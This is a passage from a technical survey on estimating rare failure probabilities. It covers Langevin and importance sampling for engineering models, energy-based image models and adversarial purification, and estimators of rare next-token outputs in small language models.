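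Each of these probabilities is for a single image. Tit and colleagues point out that the failure rate over a whole stream of noisy images can be large, because a few fragile images dominate it. If one image in ten thousand fails half the time under noise, the overall rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, even if all the others fail with probability 10⁻¹⁶. Naive sampling across many images may be enough to estimate the overall rate. Splitting and tempering are useful for estimating the failure probability of a particular input that must not fail.

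## Engineering failures whose true probability is known

Tit and colleagues had no independent count against which to check their estimate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Reliability engineering has test problems where such a check is possible. The inputs x are uncertain loads, materials or flows with a known distribution μ. A numerical model computes how the design responds, and the design fails when the safety margin h(x) is zero or negative. For some of these problems a formula gives the failure probability, and for others failures are common enough to count.

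### A cheap model and an expensive model

Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, assume that an accurate model is too slow to run often, but that a rough, differentiable approximation costs almost nothing. For a composite beam, the expensive model is a finite element analysis. The cheap one is a textbook beam equation that ignores shear and the holes in the beam. If h_C is the margin according to the cheap model, they draw inputs from the biased density

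g(x) = exp(−ℓ tanh h_C(x)) μ(x) / Z.

This is a Gibbs distribution at β = 1 with the energy ℓ tanh h_C(x) − log μ(x). The function tanh squeezes the margin into the range from −1 to 1, and ℓ sets how strongly g prefers failures. The density is positive wherever μ is, so inputs that the cheap model wrongly considers safe can still appear. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw about a million inputs from μ, run the cheap model on them, and average exp(−ℓ tanh h_C(x)). The average estimates Z.
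2. Run MALA with the gradient of the cheap model to draw inputs from g.
3. Run the expensive model on N of these inputs.
4. Give each input that fails in the expensive model the weight Z exp(ℓ tanh h_C(x)), give the others zero, and take the mean.

Only the slow model's output determines whether a sample counts as a failure, so errors in the fast model increase the variance of the estimate but don't bias it, as long as MALA really samples from g.

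Suppose that 2% of inputs fail, that the two models agree, and that margins are large enough for tanh to be −1 or 1. With ℓ = 3.26, a value from one of the tests below, exp(ℓ) is 26.0 and Z is 0.02 × 26.0 + 0.98 × 0.038 = 0.56. Then 93% of the draws fail, each with weight 0.0215, and the mean is 0.02, which matches the true failure rate. The relative variance per draw is 0.07, compared with 49 under naive sampling.

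If the fast model misses just 1% of the true failures, the relative variance rises to 7.3 and most of this gain is lost. Only about one draw from g in 72,000 hits a missed failure, and its weight is then 14 instead of 0.02. A run of 1,000 draws would almost always give a very precise estimate that is 1% too low. A larger ℓ makes these rare weights even larger, so Cheng and Doostan choose ℓ by minimising an estimate of the variance. They can do this with 100 pilot runs of the slow model, but if 1% of inputs fail, there is a 37% chance that the pilot contains no failures. Using the fast model alone gave a better ℓ for the beam.

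| Test problem | Inputs | Error of the cheap model alone | Error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow through a borehole | 8 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Borehole with changed thresholds | 8 | 36% | 1% |
| Synthetic exponential function | 1,000 | 64% | about 20% |

These are relative errors in the failure probability, from experiments with up to 10,000 evaluations of the full model. In the second row, the error was about a tenth of the error from naive sampling, which would need a hundred times as many full-model evaluations to match it. A fourth problem, heat conduction with 400 random inputs, used a neural network as the surrogate model. With fewer than 100 full-model evaluations, the method reduced the relative error only from 85% to 65%.

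The estimates in both high-dimensional problems were also biased by about 2%, which Cheng and Doostan attribute to the Langevin sampler. The settings for the 1,000-input problem support this. Its burn-in of 10,000 steps, each of size 10⁻⁵, gives the noise in each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.45, while each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. The chains typically start at the centre, so their positions at the end of the burn-in probably still depended on where they started. On this problem, the method outperformed naive sampling only up to about 300 high-fidelity runs.

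Nearly all the failure probabilities in these tests lie between 1% and 5%, and step 1 would not work for much rarer failures. If p is 10⁻⁹, ℓ has to be about 10.4 before half of g lies in F. Failures then supply half of Z, but a million draws from μ will almost certainly contain none, so the estimates of Z and the failure probability will be half their true values. Cheng and Doostan also set the low-fidelity model's failure threshold so that its failure rate would be in the expected range, which requires some prior knowledge of the answer.

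### An interacting ensemble

Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for Rare Event Sampling*, use no cheap model. They define the penalty V(x) = max{h(x), 0}, as Tit and colleagues do, but square it. The energy is

Φ(x) = V(x)²/(2R) − log μ(x).

A small R has the same effect as a high β. The convergence theory requires a smooth energy, so a further step smooths the kink in V at the boundary of F. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that as R goes to zero, the Gibbs distribution approaches μ restricted to F, however wide the smoothed strip is.

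The sampler comes from Garbuno-Inigo, Nüsken and Reich (2019), in *Affine invariant interacting Langevin dynamics for Bayesian inference*. It moves J particles at once:

dxⱼ = −C∇Φ(xⱼ) dt + ((d + 1)/J)(xⱼ − m) dt + √2 C^(1/2) dWⱼ.

Here m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the particles' current positions, and d is the number of inputs. In a long, thin region, an ordinary Langevin chain needs steps small enough for the narrow direction, so it moves slowly along the long one. Multiplying by C gives the particles longer steps in directions where they are already spread out. The middle term corrects for changes in C as the particles move. "Affine invariant" means that stretching or shearing the coordinates, for example by measuring one input in millimetres instead of metres, doesn't change how the sampler behaves.

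For models without a gradient, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the downhill direction from the ensemble. They compute the covariance D between the particles' positions and their penalties, and replace the penalty's part of the drift with −D V(xⱼ)/R. If particles further to the right have lower penalties, D is negative and the term moves particles to the right. The estimate is exact when V is linear across the ensemble. Otherwise it is an approximation with no convergence proof.

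The failure probability still has to be estimated from the ensemble. One way is to multiply the fraction of particles in F by Z, computed from the same particles as the inverse of the mean of exp(V²/(2R)). This proved unstable because a single stray particle can dominate the mean. At R = 0.01, the exponential is 1.6 for a particle with V = 0.1 and 268,000 for a stray particle with V = 0.5.

The better option is to fit a Gaussian mixture to the particles, draw fresh points from it, and weight each failure by μ(x)/g(x), where g is now the fitted mixture. The mixture's density has a known formula, so Z isn't needed. The particles also don't have to represent their target exactly, because the weights correct for the difference as long as the mixture covers F.

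### Tests with common and rare failures

The simplest test has two Gaussian inputs, a convex failure region and a failure probability of 4.21 × 10⁻³. Ensembles of 100 and 1,000 particles gave almost the same error, which shrank with the number of importance draws at the usual rate of 1/√n. One or two Gaussians were enough. In a six-dimensional model of three atmospheric vortices, with a failure probability of 0.0592, larger ensembles reduced the error. In an ensemble of 1,000 particles, 566 were in the failure region F, compared with about 59 expected under μ.

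In the saddle-point test, a trajectory starts near an unstable equilibrium and "fails" if it stays close to the equilibrium for one unit of time. The starting points that lead to failure form an ellipse. Five naive runs of 10⁸ samples each gave a reference probability of 0.0676, with a relative standard error of about 0.02%. The reference is very precise, but about one draw in fifteen fails, so this is a poor test of a rare-event method. Naive sampling reaches 10% accuracy with about 1,400 draws, and an ensemble of 100 particles drawn from μ would start with about seven already in F. The test can expose a mistake in the weights, but it can't show whether the sampler would find a region that none of its particles start in.

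Chakraborty and colleagues also moved the centre of μ in the convex problem away from F, which made failures so rare that 10⁸ naive draws contained none. Their reference value of 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the average of five runs of their own method, so it could contain an error that all the runs share, but the problem is simple enough to check independently. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, F is the set u ≥ 2.5 + 0.2v², where u and v are independent Gaussians with variance 0.8 and means −2.83 and 0. For each v the failure probability is a Gaussian tail, and averaging over v gives 7.15 × 10⁻¹⁰. The method therefore works for failures this rare, at least with two inputs and a single convex region.

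*Affine invariant interacting Langevin dynamics in Markov chain importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar method on a rare failure with 100 inputs, each an independent standard Gaussian. The design fails when the sum of the inputs, divided by 10, reaches 5. That scaled sum is itself a standard Gaussian, so the failure probability is exactly that of the earlier tail example, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

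They first ran 50 ordinary Langevin chains for 100 steps and then took 2,000 importance draws, using 7,000 model calls in total. If the smoothing of the failure boundary was too sharp or too gentle, the relative error approached 100%, as it would if every estimate were zero. The range of smoothing that worked also depended on the step size. When the program set the step size and stopping time automatically, the error settled at about 30%, even with very sharp smoothing. Naive sampling needs 39 million draws for that accuracy, so the saving is large, though only one of the 100 directions affects failure.

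### A missed failure region

Let μ be a standard Gaussian, with failures at x > 4 and at x < −3.5. The two regions have probabilities 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, so the total failure probability μ(F) is 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose an analyst knows of one failure just above 4 and starts all the particles there. Langevin moves are local, so the particles stay on that side, and the analyst fits a Gaussian centred on 4 (with variance 1, to keep the arithmetic simple). The table compares this Gaussian with a mixture that covers both regions.

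| Fitted distribution | Typical estimate | Relative standard error, 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian at 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7% |
| Equal mixture of Gaussians at 4 and −3.5 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8% |

The first estimate is one eighth of the true probability, yet it appears slightly more precise than the correct estimate. With 200,000 draws, its standard error falls to 0.5%, but the estimate stays near the same wrong value.

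Weight degeneracy, in which a few draws carry most of the total weight, usually shows up as a low effective sample size. In this example it is a healthy 360 or so, out of about 1,000 failing draws. As in the earlier example with failures in both tails, the draws that would have huge weights never occur.

Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that general-purpose methods can underestimate failure probabilities in this way without any standard diagnostic detecting it. Cheng and Doostan did test MALA on a function with two failure regions, and it found both. But all 100 chains started at the midpoint between the regions, which is about the most favourable starting point possible.

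Arief and colleagues instead aim for an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier to outline a region that contains all of F, then place a sampling distribution at each locally most likely point of that region. If the region misses no failures, the result overestimates the failure probability. They can guarantee this only when increasing any input of a failing case always gives another failing case. Image classifiers generally don't meet this condition, because brightening some pixels of a misclassified photograph can make its classification correct.

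### From engineering models to neural networks

Tests on image classifiers showed that the gradient and the margin carry over directly to neural networks. A smaller network could serve as the faster model. However, a system that returns only pass or fail gives the sampler no margin to follow. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that some methods for compute-intensive simulators may not work on pass/fail outputs or scale to networks that process images.

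Dimension is a greater obstacle for the ensemble method. Its convergence theorem requires more than d + 1 particles, or at least 786 for an MNIST digit and about 150,000 for an ImageNet photograph. With d particles or fewer, the ensemble cannot leave the flat subspace that its starting points span. A full Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 images has 4.7 million variances and covariances, and in 3,072 dimensions even a 10% error in the variances ruins the weights. The bi-fidelity weights avoid this problem because they depend only on the low-fidelity model's margin. In any dimension, the largest weight is at most exp(2ℓ) times the smallest. For very rare failures, the bi-fidelity method would have to estimate its Z using a series of temperatures like that of Tit and colleagues.

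A trusted reference value is harder to replace, because the failure region of a trained network can't be reduced to one integral like the two-input problem above. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, finds that even in engineering, most estimates based on surrogate models lack the guarantees that certification would require. He asks for an upper bound that holds for a feasible number of runs, not just convergence with unlimited runs. Ideally, the bound would be of the same order of magnitude as the true probability. The only deterministic bounds he knows of depend on geometric properties of the model that are difficult to verify.

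## Learned energies of images and samplers that do not converge

An analyst can write down the distribution of the inputs for noisy photographs and uncertain loads, but nobody can do this for photographs themselves, so an energy-based image model learns their distribution from examples. A neural network with parameters θ assigns each image x an energy U_θ(x), and Langevin steps on this energy generate new images. If the sampler matches the model's Gibbs distribution μ, which it may not, then μ(F) is the probability of generating a forbidden image. If μ also matches the distribution of real images, which is not guaranteed either, then μ(F) is also the frequency of forbidden images among real ones.

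### Training with the sampler's own images

The aim of training is to find the θ that makes the training images most probable. With β = 1, the negative log-likelihood of one image is U_θ(x) + log Z(θ), where the partition function Z now depends on θ. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the first term. For the second, differentiating the integral Z(θ) gives

∇_θ log Z(θ) = −∫ ∇_θU_θ(x) exp(−U_θ(x)) dx / Z(θ),

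which is minus the average of ∇_θU_θ under μ. The gradient of the loss is therefore

(average of ∇_θU_θ over real images) − (average of ∇_θU_θ over samples from μ).

Z no longer appears, but every training step needs samples from μ. In practice, each training step takes a batch of real images, generates another with L Langevin steps, and changes θ to lower the energy of the real images and raise that of the generated ones. Many methods save time by storing generated images in a buffer and starting later chains from them. Du and Mordatch started 95% of their chains from the buffer and the rest from fresh noise.

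### A wrong energy that generates the right images

The derivation requires chains that have mixed, but L is often only about 100. A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and the energy is U_θ(x) = θx²/2, so that the correct value is θ = 1. The loss gradient is then half the difference between the variance of the data and the variance of the samples. Each Langevin run starts from Gaussian noise with variance 100 and lasts one unit of time, after which the variance is

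100e^(−2θ) + (1 − e^(−2θ))/θ.

At θ = 1 the samples have variance 14.4. They are too spread out, so training increases θ, which makes the energy steeper and pulls the samples in faster. Training stops at θ = 2.55, where the samples have variance 1 and exactly the same distribution as the data. The Gibbs distribution for this energy has a variance of only 1/2.55, or 0.39, so a longer run would move the samples away from the data.

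Du and Mordatch took the apparent match between their samples and the data as evidence that the model's distribution also matched the data. This inference fails completely in the example. They did notice that their images became more saturated after many sampling steps.

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, showed that the problem was general. They took energies learned by existing methods and ran the sampler for much longer than in training. The images always became oversaturated and unrealistic, with much lower energy than real photographs. The learned distributions therefore put most of their probability on images unlike any in the training data, even though 100 sampling steps from noise could produce realistic flowers and faces.

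They distinguish two properties of training. The first is whether the difference in average energy between real and generated images keeps switching sign. If it does, training is stable and the generated images can look good. The second is whether the generated images come from a chain that has approximately converged to μ. Only the second determines whether long runs stay realistic, and it can't be inferred from good short-run images. When chains start from noise and the Langevin noise is weak, training adjusts the steepness of the energy so that L steps cover the distance from noise to a realistic image. Doubling L just halves the length of each step. The one-dimensional example has the same flaw.

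Nijkamp and colleagues also trained energies whose images stayed realistic during long Langevin runs. This required Langevin noise of the right size (about 0.015 per step for 32-by-32 images with values from −1 to 1) and plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser. Training needed about 20,000 Langevin steps per batch when the runs started from noise, but only 500 when they continued from a store of 10,000 images.

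Nijkamp and colleagues use "convergent" in a limited sense. They accept long chains that start from data or stored images as approximate samples from μ, even if the chains never cross between different kinds of image. Such chains can be used to check that each kind stays realistic, but not that μ gives each kind the right share of the probability, and estimating μ(F) requires those shares.

### Two failure probabilities for one model

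The probability of F under the learned Gibbs distribution differs from the probability that a short-run sampler produces an image in F. In the one-dimensional example, where F is the set x > 3, the short-run sampler produces a point in F with probability 1.35 × 10⁻³, which matches the data. The Gibbs probability is 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, about 1,600 times smaller. The Gibbs probability can also be larger than the sampler's. If all runs start at zero, training settles at θ = 0.80, and the Gibbs probability of F is 2.7 times the sampler's.

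If a product generates images with 100 Langevin steps, its users are exposed to the failure rate of those 100 steps. A perfectly mixed MALA chain would instead estimate the failure rate under the Gibbs distribution, which can differ. Some samplers don't target a Gibbs distribution at all. Nijkamp and colleagues generated their realistic short-run images with the Langevin noise switched off, which leaves gradient descent from a random starting image.

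Rare-event methods used for classifiers can still estimate the short-run failure rate, because the sampler is a fixed function of random numbers with a known distribution. A 100-step run on a small colour image uses 3,072 random numbers for the start and for each step, or 310,272 in total. Splitting could treat these numbers as the input and the generated image as the output. Gradient-guided moves would be harder, because they need backpropagation through the whole run. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, found that this needed too much memory even with 40 steps, and differentiated only through the last step.

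### Cleaning attacked images

Learned energies can also help defend against attackers, who can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, ran the attacked image through 1,500 Langevin steps before classifying it. The steps gradually erase the attacker's changes, but the main features remain because the chain seldom moves from one kind of image to another. The defence therefore needs an energy whose long runs produce realistic images and a chain that has not fully mixed. After full mixing, the chain would retain no information about the original image, so with ten equally common classes the label would be right only 10% of the time.

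Each run gives a different cleaned image, so Hill and colleagues used 150 parallel runs. The fraction of runs with the correct label would estimate the probability of correct classification after cleaning. They instead averaged the classifier's raw scores over the runs and chose the class with the highest average, which can give the wrong label even when most runs are correct. For example, if the correct class leads by 1 in 90% of runs and trails by 20 in the other 10%, its average lead is −1.1. They found that the final labels of many images varied when they used about 10 runs but were consistent when they used about 150. For estimating the probability of rare failures, 150 runs are very few, because even if all of them are correct, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2% on the error rate.

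The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0% | – |
| 10 Langevin steps | 95.9% | 0.01% | – |
| 1,500 Langevin steps | 84.1% | 78.9% | 54.9% |

Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,000 steps. How the energy was trained mattered as much as the length of the run. Hill and colleagues used Adam for the first 50,000 batches and plain gradient descent for the next 100,000, after which long runs produced images similar to those from short runs. The same network trained with Adam throughout failed as a defence because its long runs produced oversaturated images that the classifier could not recognise.

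The attack designed for the defence averages the classifier's gradients over 15 cleaned copies and applies the result to the original image, as if cleaning had changed nothing. This is an approximation, so a better attack might lower accuracy below 54.9%. For comparison, classifiers trained on attacked images had accuracies between 45.8% and 62.5% in work the paper cites.

Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, built on this defence to find out whether faster Gibbs sampling, which quantum computers might one day provide, would make image models more secure. They trained five energies on CIFAR-10, with 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 Langevin steps per batch. For each attack strength they then cleaned 1,000 attacked images, again with 1,500 steps and 150 parallel runs.

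More steps during training led to higher accuracy after cleaning. Crum and colleagues extended a straight line through the results and projected that 247 to 655 training steps would restore the classifier's original accuracy, depending on the attack. These projections are shaky because they go well beyond the 200 steps tested and don't increase consistently with the strength of the attack. They are 655 steps for changes of 7/255, 419 for 11/255 and 338 for no attack. With only one energy per setting, chance differences between training runs could explain much of this inconsistency. The attack designed to defeat the defence reduced accuracy substantially, although energies trained with more steps still resisted it better.

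Crum and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of images with similar confidence, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. If 300 of 1,000 images have an average confidence of 92% but an accuracy of 80%, that group adds 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. The error fell slowly as the number of training steps rose, but they plot this trend without listing the values. Because the error is an average over 1,000 images, it cannot show whether the confidence is right for one-in-a-million failures.

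### Long runs in 2025 and 2026

Convergence was still the exception in 2022, when Hill, Mitchell and colleagues described in *EBM Life Cycle* a "near universal tendency" of energies to favour unrealistic images in the long run. They trained a separate model for each purpose, using 20 to 200 sampling steps to generate images, 1,000 to 3,000 to clean attacked ones, and at least 50,000 to model probabilities.

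Image quality has improved greatly since then. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10 it was 40.6 for Du and Mordatch's single model and 22.1 for the best short-run model of 2022. In *Energy Matching*, Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues (2025) reached 3.34 with a single energy. They first train the energy so that its slope carries noise to images along nearly straight paths. They then add the usual comparison of real and generated images, starting half the chains from real images and half from noise. The sampler follows the slope without noise at first, and the temperature rises as it nears realistic images.

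Their theory guarantees convergence only in infinite time, but they report that FID levels off by a sampling time of 3.25. This is encouraging, since samples from the older energies got worse when the sampler ran for longer. However, FID summarises thousands of images, so the mass of a region could rise or fall from 10⁻⁶ by a factor of 100 without visibly changing the score.

Lee and colleagues reported less encouraging results in October 2026. Their model samples in a compressed space of 4,096 numbers to generate ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, far larger than earlier models of this kind could handle. They trained it with 40 sampling steps and then varied the number used to generate each image, usually starting from a stored image. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble a generated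 one.

| Steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Longer runs make individual images more realistic but cover less of the variety in real photographs. A sampler converging to the distribution of real images would not lose this variety. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to samples gathering in high-density regions, and they acknowledge that their training gradient is biased because the sampler's distribution differs from the model's. Any failure frequency measured at 60 steps could therefore change at 80.

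The step settings Lee and colleagues used also leave it unclear which Gibbs distribution the sampler might be approaching. They multiply the energy gradient by 500 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the Langevin formula this means h = 500 and √(2h/β) = 0.05, so β = 400,000, whereas the training objective assumes β = 1. With steps this large, the samples may not follow the Gibbs distribution for either value of β. Lee and colleagues chose these settings because they worked well in training, and researchers had made similar choices for earlier models.

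*Uniform-in-time convergence bounds for Persistent Contrastive Divergence algorithms* (Valsecchi Oliva, Akyildiz and Duncan, 2025) analyses a method that updates the parameters and the stored samples together. It bounds the method's error by a sum of three terms, which come from the finite step size, the samples lagging behind the changing parameters, and the noise in the parameters. Training with a bound on the error is therefore possible in principle, but large image models such as Lee's still rely on short runs with settings chosen by experiment.

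### Where the training images are missing

Valsecchi Oliva and colleagues measure error relative to the maximum-likelihood solution, the θ that best fits the training images. Even that solution can be badly wrong about rare failures, and better sampling doesn't correct this error.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Suppose none of them lies in F, and two energies differ only there. The first gives F a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the second gives it 10⁻⁵, with the probability elsewhere scaled down so that the total stays 1. The training set's likelihood under the second energy is then about (1 − 10⁻⁵)^50,000, or 0.61, times its likelihood under the first. The training set therefore provides little evidence for choosing between the energies, even though their failure probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000. Inside F, the energies differ by only about ln(10,000), or 9.2.

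Maximum likelihood, applied strictly, would remove all probability mass from F, because F contains no real images to keep the energy there low. But a real network cannot change the energy in F without also changing it for similar images elsewhere, so the energy in F depends on how the network generalises. A perfect sampler would then give a very precise estimate of the probability that the model assigns to F, whether or not that probability is right.

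Lee and colleagues tested how well their energy distinguishes images outside its training set from ImageNet photographs. They measured the probability that an outside image gets the higher energy, which would be 0.5 by guessing. It was 0.90 for a collection of plants and animals, 0.69 for textures and 0.64 for each of two collections of scenes, with an average of 0.72. The scene therefore got the lower energy in about a third of comparisons. These errors don't translate directly into errors in probability mass, since a low-energy region can have very little volume, as the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian does. But they show that the energy is an unreliable guide to whether an image is unusual. In the earlier defence experiments, attacked images had only marginally higher energy than clean ones, although the undefended classifier misclassified every attacked image.

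To keep sampling stable, Lee and colleagues confine the compressed images to a ball that contains over 99.99% of the training examples, which cuts off part of the tail. The sampler can never produce anything outside the ball, so a real failure there gets an estimated probability of zero. Correcting such errors requires information about F itself, such as known failures or a separate measurement of how often failures occur.

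## Rare next tokens in small language models

An analyst studying a language model can specify the distribution of inputs exactly, which avoids the errors of a learned energy. Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark on this idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety research group.

Wu and Hilton always pick the token i with the highest score zᵢ(x), or logit, as the next token, rather than picking partly at random as most chat systems do. The text x alone therefore determines the output. They choose a target token t and want to know the probability p = μ(F) that a random text makes t the next token, where μ is the distribution of texts and F is the set of texts for which t has the highest logit.

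They use eight distributions of texts:

| Name | Tokens per text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, as in Python names |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
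| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word pieces |
| icl | 29 | A pattern of the form "A for … R for …", filled with random words that start with the right letter |

The random tokens in a text are independent, so μ(x) is a product of known probabilities and its partition function is 1. But an "english" text is a string of common words in random order, which no user would write.

The three models have 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on web text and Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts from each distribution to get reference probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, though for hex, two of the models had fewer than 256 such tokens. The reference probabilities are rough at the lower end of this range because a token with p = 10⁻⁹ should appear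 about four times in the reference run. Parulekar and Liu calculate that this gives a relative standard error of 48%.

Each estimator was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many draws, naive sampling has a 48% chance of drawing the target at least once if its probability is 10⁻⁵, but only a 0.7% chance if its probability is 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton therefore represent naive sampling by the best single guess for all tokens.

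### Searching for texts that trigger the token

Two of the estimators use importance sampling, drawing texts from a distribution g that makes t more likely. They use gradients to find which tokens make t more likely. The model receives each token as a list of 48,262 numbers, all 0 except one, which is 1. The gradient of z_t with respect to this list approximates how z_t would change if any other token replaced the current one.

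Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and changes the token probabilities at each one:

gᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ μᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is the average gradient for token xᵢ at position i, and a lower temperature T makes the preference stronger. The average is over texts from g, which depends on s, so the program refines g and s together. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 texts from the current g, updates a running average of the gradients, and adjusts g.

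ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. Suppose t has the largest logit only when the last two tokens are identical. Averaged over many texts, no particular token raises z_t, so g stays close to μ and ITGIS barely improves on naive sampling.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole text instead:

g(x) = μ(x) exp(z_t(x)/T) / Z.

This tilted distribution is a Gibbs distribution over texts. Relative to μ, the energy is −z_t(x) and the inverse temperature β is 1/T. Texts don't allow the small continuous steps of Langevin dynamics, so the chain changes one token at a time:

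1. Pick a random position i and compute the gradient of z_t there.
2. Propose a replacement token with probability proportional to μᵢ times exp(gradient/T).
3. Accept or reject the new text with the Metropolis test for g, as in MALA.

Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method of searching for prompts that jailbreak a model. They ran 32 chains in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048. For a text of 33 tokens, the discarded steps amount to about 31 proposals per position.

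The weight μ(x)/g(x) equals Z exp(−z_t(x)/T). Wu and Hilton estimate the unknown Z from the same texts, as the inverse of the average of exp(−z_t(x)/T), much as Chakraborty and colleagues do with their particles. The estimate becomes

(sum of exp(−z_t/T) over the sampled texts in F) / (sum of exp(−z_t/T) over all sampled texts).

Suppose T = 1 and a chain visits four texts with target logits of 2, 5, 9 and 10, and t has the highest logit only in the last. The estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The text with a target logit of 2 makes up 95% of the denominator, and without it the estimate would be about 20 times higher. So the result can depend heavily on texts with low target logits, which the chain seldom visits because it favours high ones. Wu and Hilton nevertheless report that how they estimated Z mattered little in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

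### When the search finds nothing

If no sampled text makes t win, both methods return zero. This can happen even when g is much better than μ. Suppose that t wins only if three particular tokens appear at three particular positions, and that each has a probability of 1/1000 under μ, so p = 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that g favours each of these tokens by a factor of e³, or about 20, relative to the other tokens at that position. All three then appear together with probability 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, 7,700 times more often than under μ. Even so, 65,536 draws from g contain no success in 61% of runs. The other runs return at least 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the true value, so no run gives an estimate close to p, even though the estimator is unbiased.

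The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when no search would find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can find an input for a given code. The codes behave like random numbers, so each should appear with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### Recombining activations

The other two estimators can work without any samples in which t has the highest logit. They run the model on random texts and extrapolate from its logits or internal activations. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, records how far z_t is from the highest logit and treats this difference as Gaussian. If z_t is 15 below the highest logit on average, with a standard deviation of 3, it has to rise by five standard deviations to reach the top, and the Gaussian tail gives a probability of 2.87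 × 10⁻⁷. In practice, Wu and Hilton replace the exact tail with a similar formula and fit its constants to the reference probabilities.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes better use of the same runs:

1. Run the model on n random texts and record v, the 512 activations from which it computes the logits.
2. Convert each v to u = A⁻¹(v − m), where m is the mean of the recorded activations and AAᵀ is their covariance matrix. The coordinates of u have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
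3. Find the shortest u for which t has the highest logit, and call its direction d.
4. Split each recorded u into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of these n² combinations for which t has the highest logit.

Suppose, for example, that the model outputs t when a + b exceeds 5, and that four texts give the pairs (a, b) = (2.1, 0.3), (−0.4, 3.2), (0.5, −1.0) and (−1.2, 0.8). None of these pairs has a sum above 5, but the a of the first and the b of the second add up to 5.3. This is the only one of the 16 combinations of an a with a b that exceeds 5, so the estimate is 1/16.

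With n = 2¹⁶, the method produces 2³² combinations, as many as there were texts in the reference run. The logits are linear in u, so the region where t has the largest logit is an intersection of 48,261 half-spaces and therefore convex. For each b, the successful values of a form a single interval, so after sorting, the program can count them quickly without checking every combination.

If the activations were Gaussian, the shortest u in step 3 would be the most likely one for which t wins. Bai and colleagues use such points to place their sampling distributions. Here the point is used to get a direction that contributes strongly to the event, which is needed because recombination only helps if a and b both contribute. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with independent Gaussian a and b and a single threshold. For p = 10⁻⁹, about 30,000 texts are enough to get a positive estimate if a and b contribute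 equally. About 100,000 are needed if b counts twice as much as a, and 10⁹ if only one of them matters, as with naive sampling.

QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose t wins only when both are large, each is large in one text in a thousand, and they are never large together. The correlation between these two events is only −0.001, but recombination gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ instead of zero. More samples don't correct this error. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with a larger budget but then levelled off at a worse score than the search methods.

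### Which estimator did best

Wu and Hilton score an estimate p̂ of the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. The loss depends only on the ratio p/p̂, so the same relative error counts as much at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is 1.4 when the estimate is ten times too high and 6.7 when it is ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

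| Model | Constant guess | Gaussian difference | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
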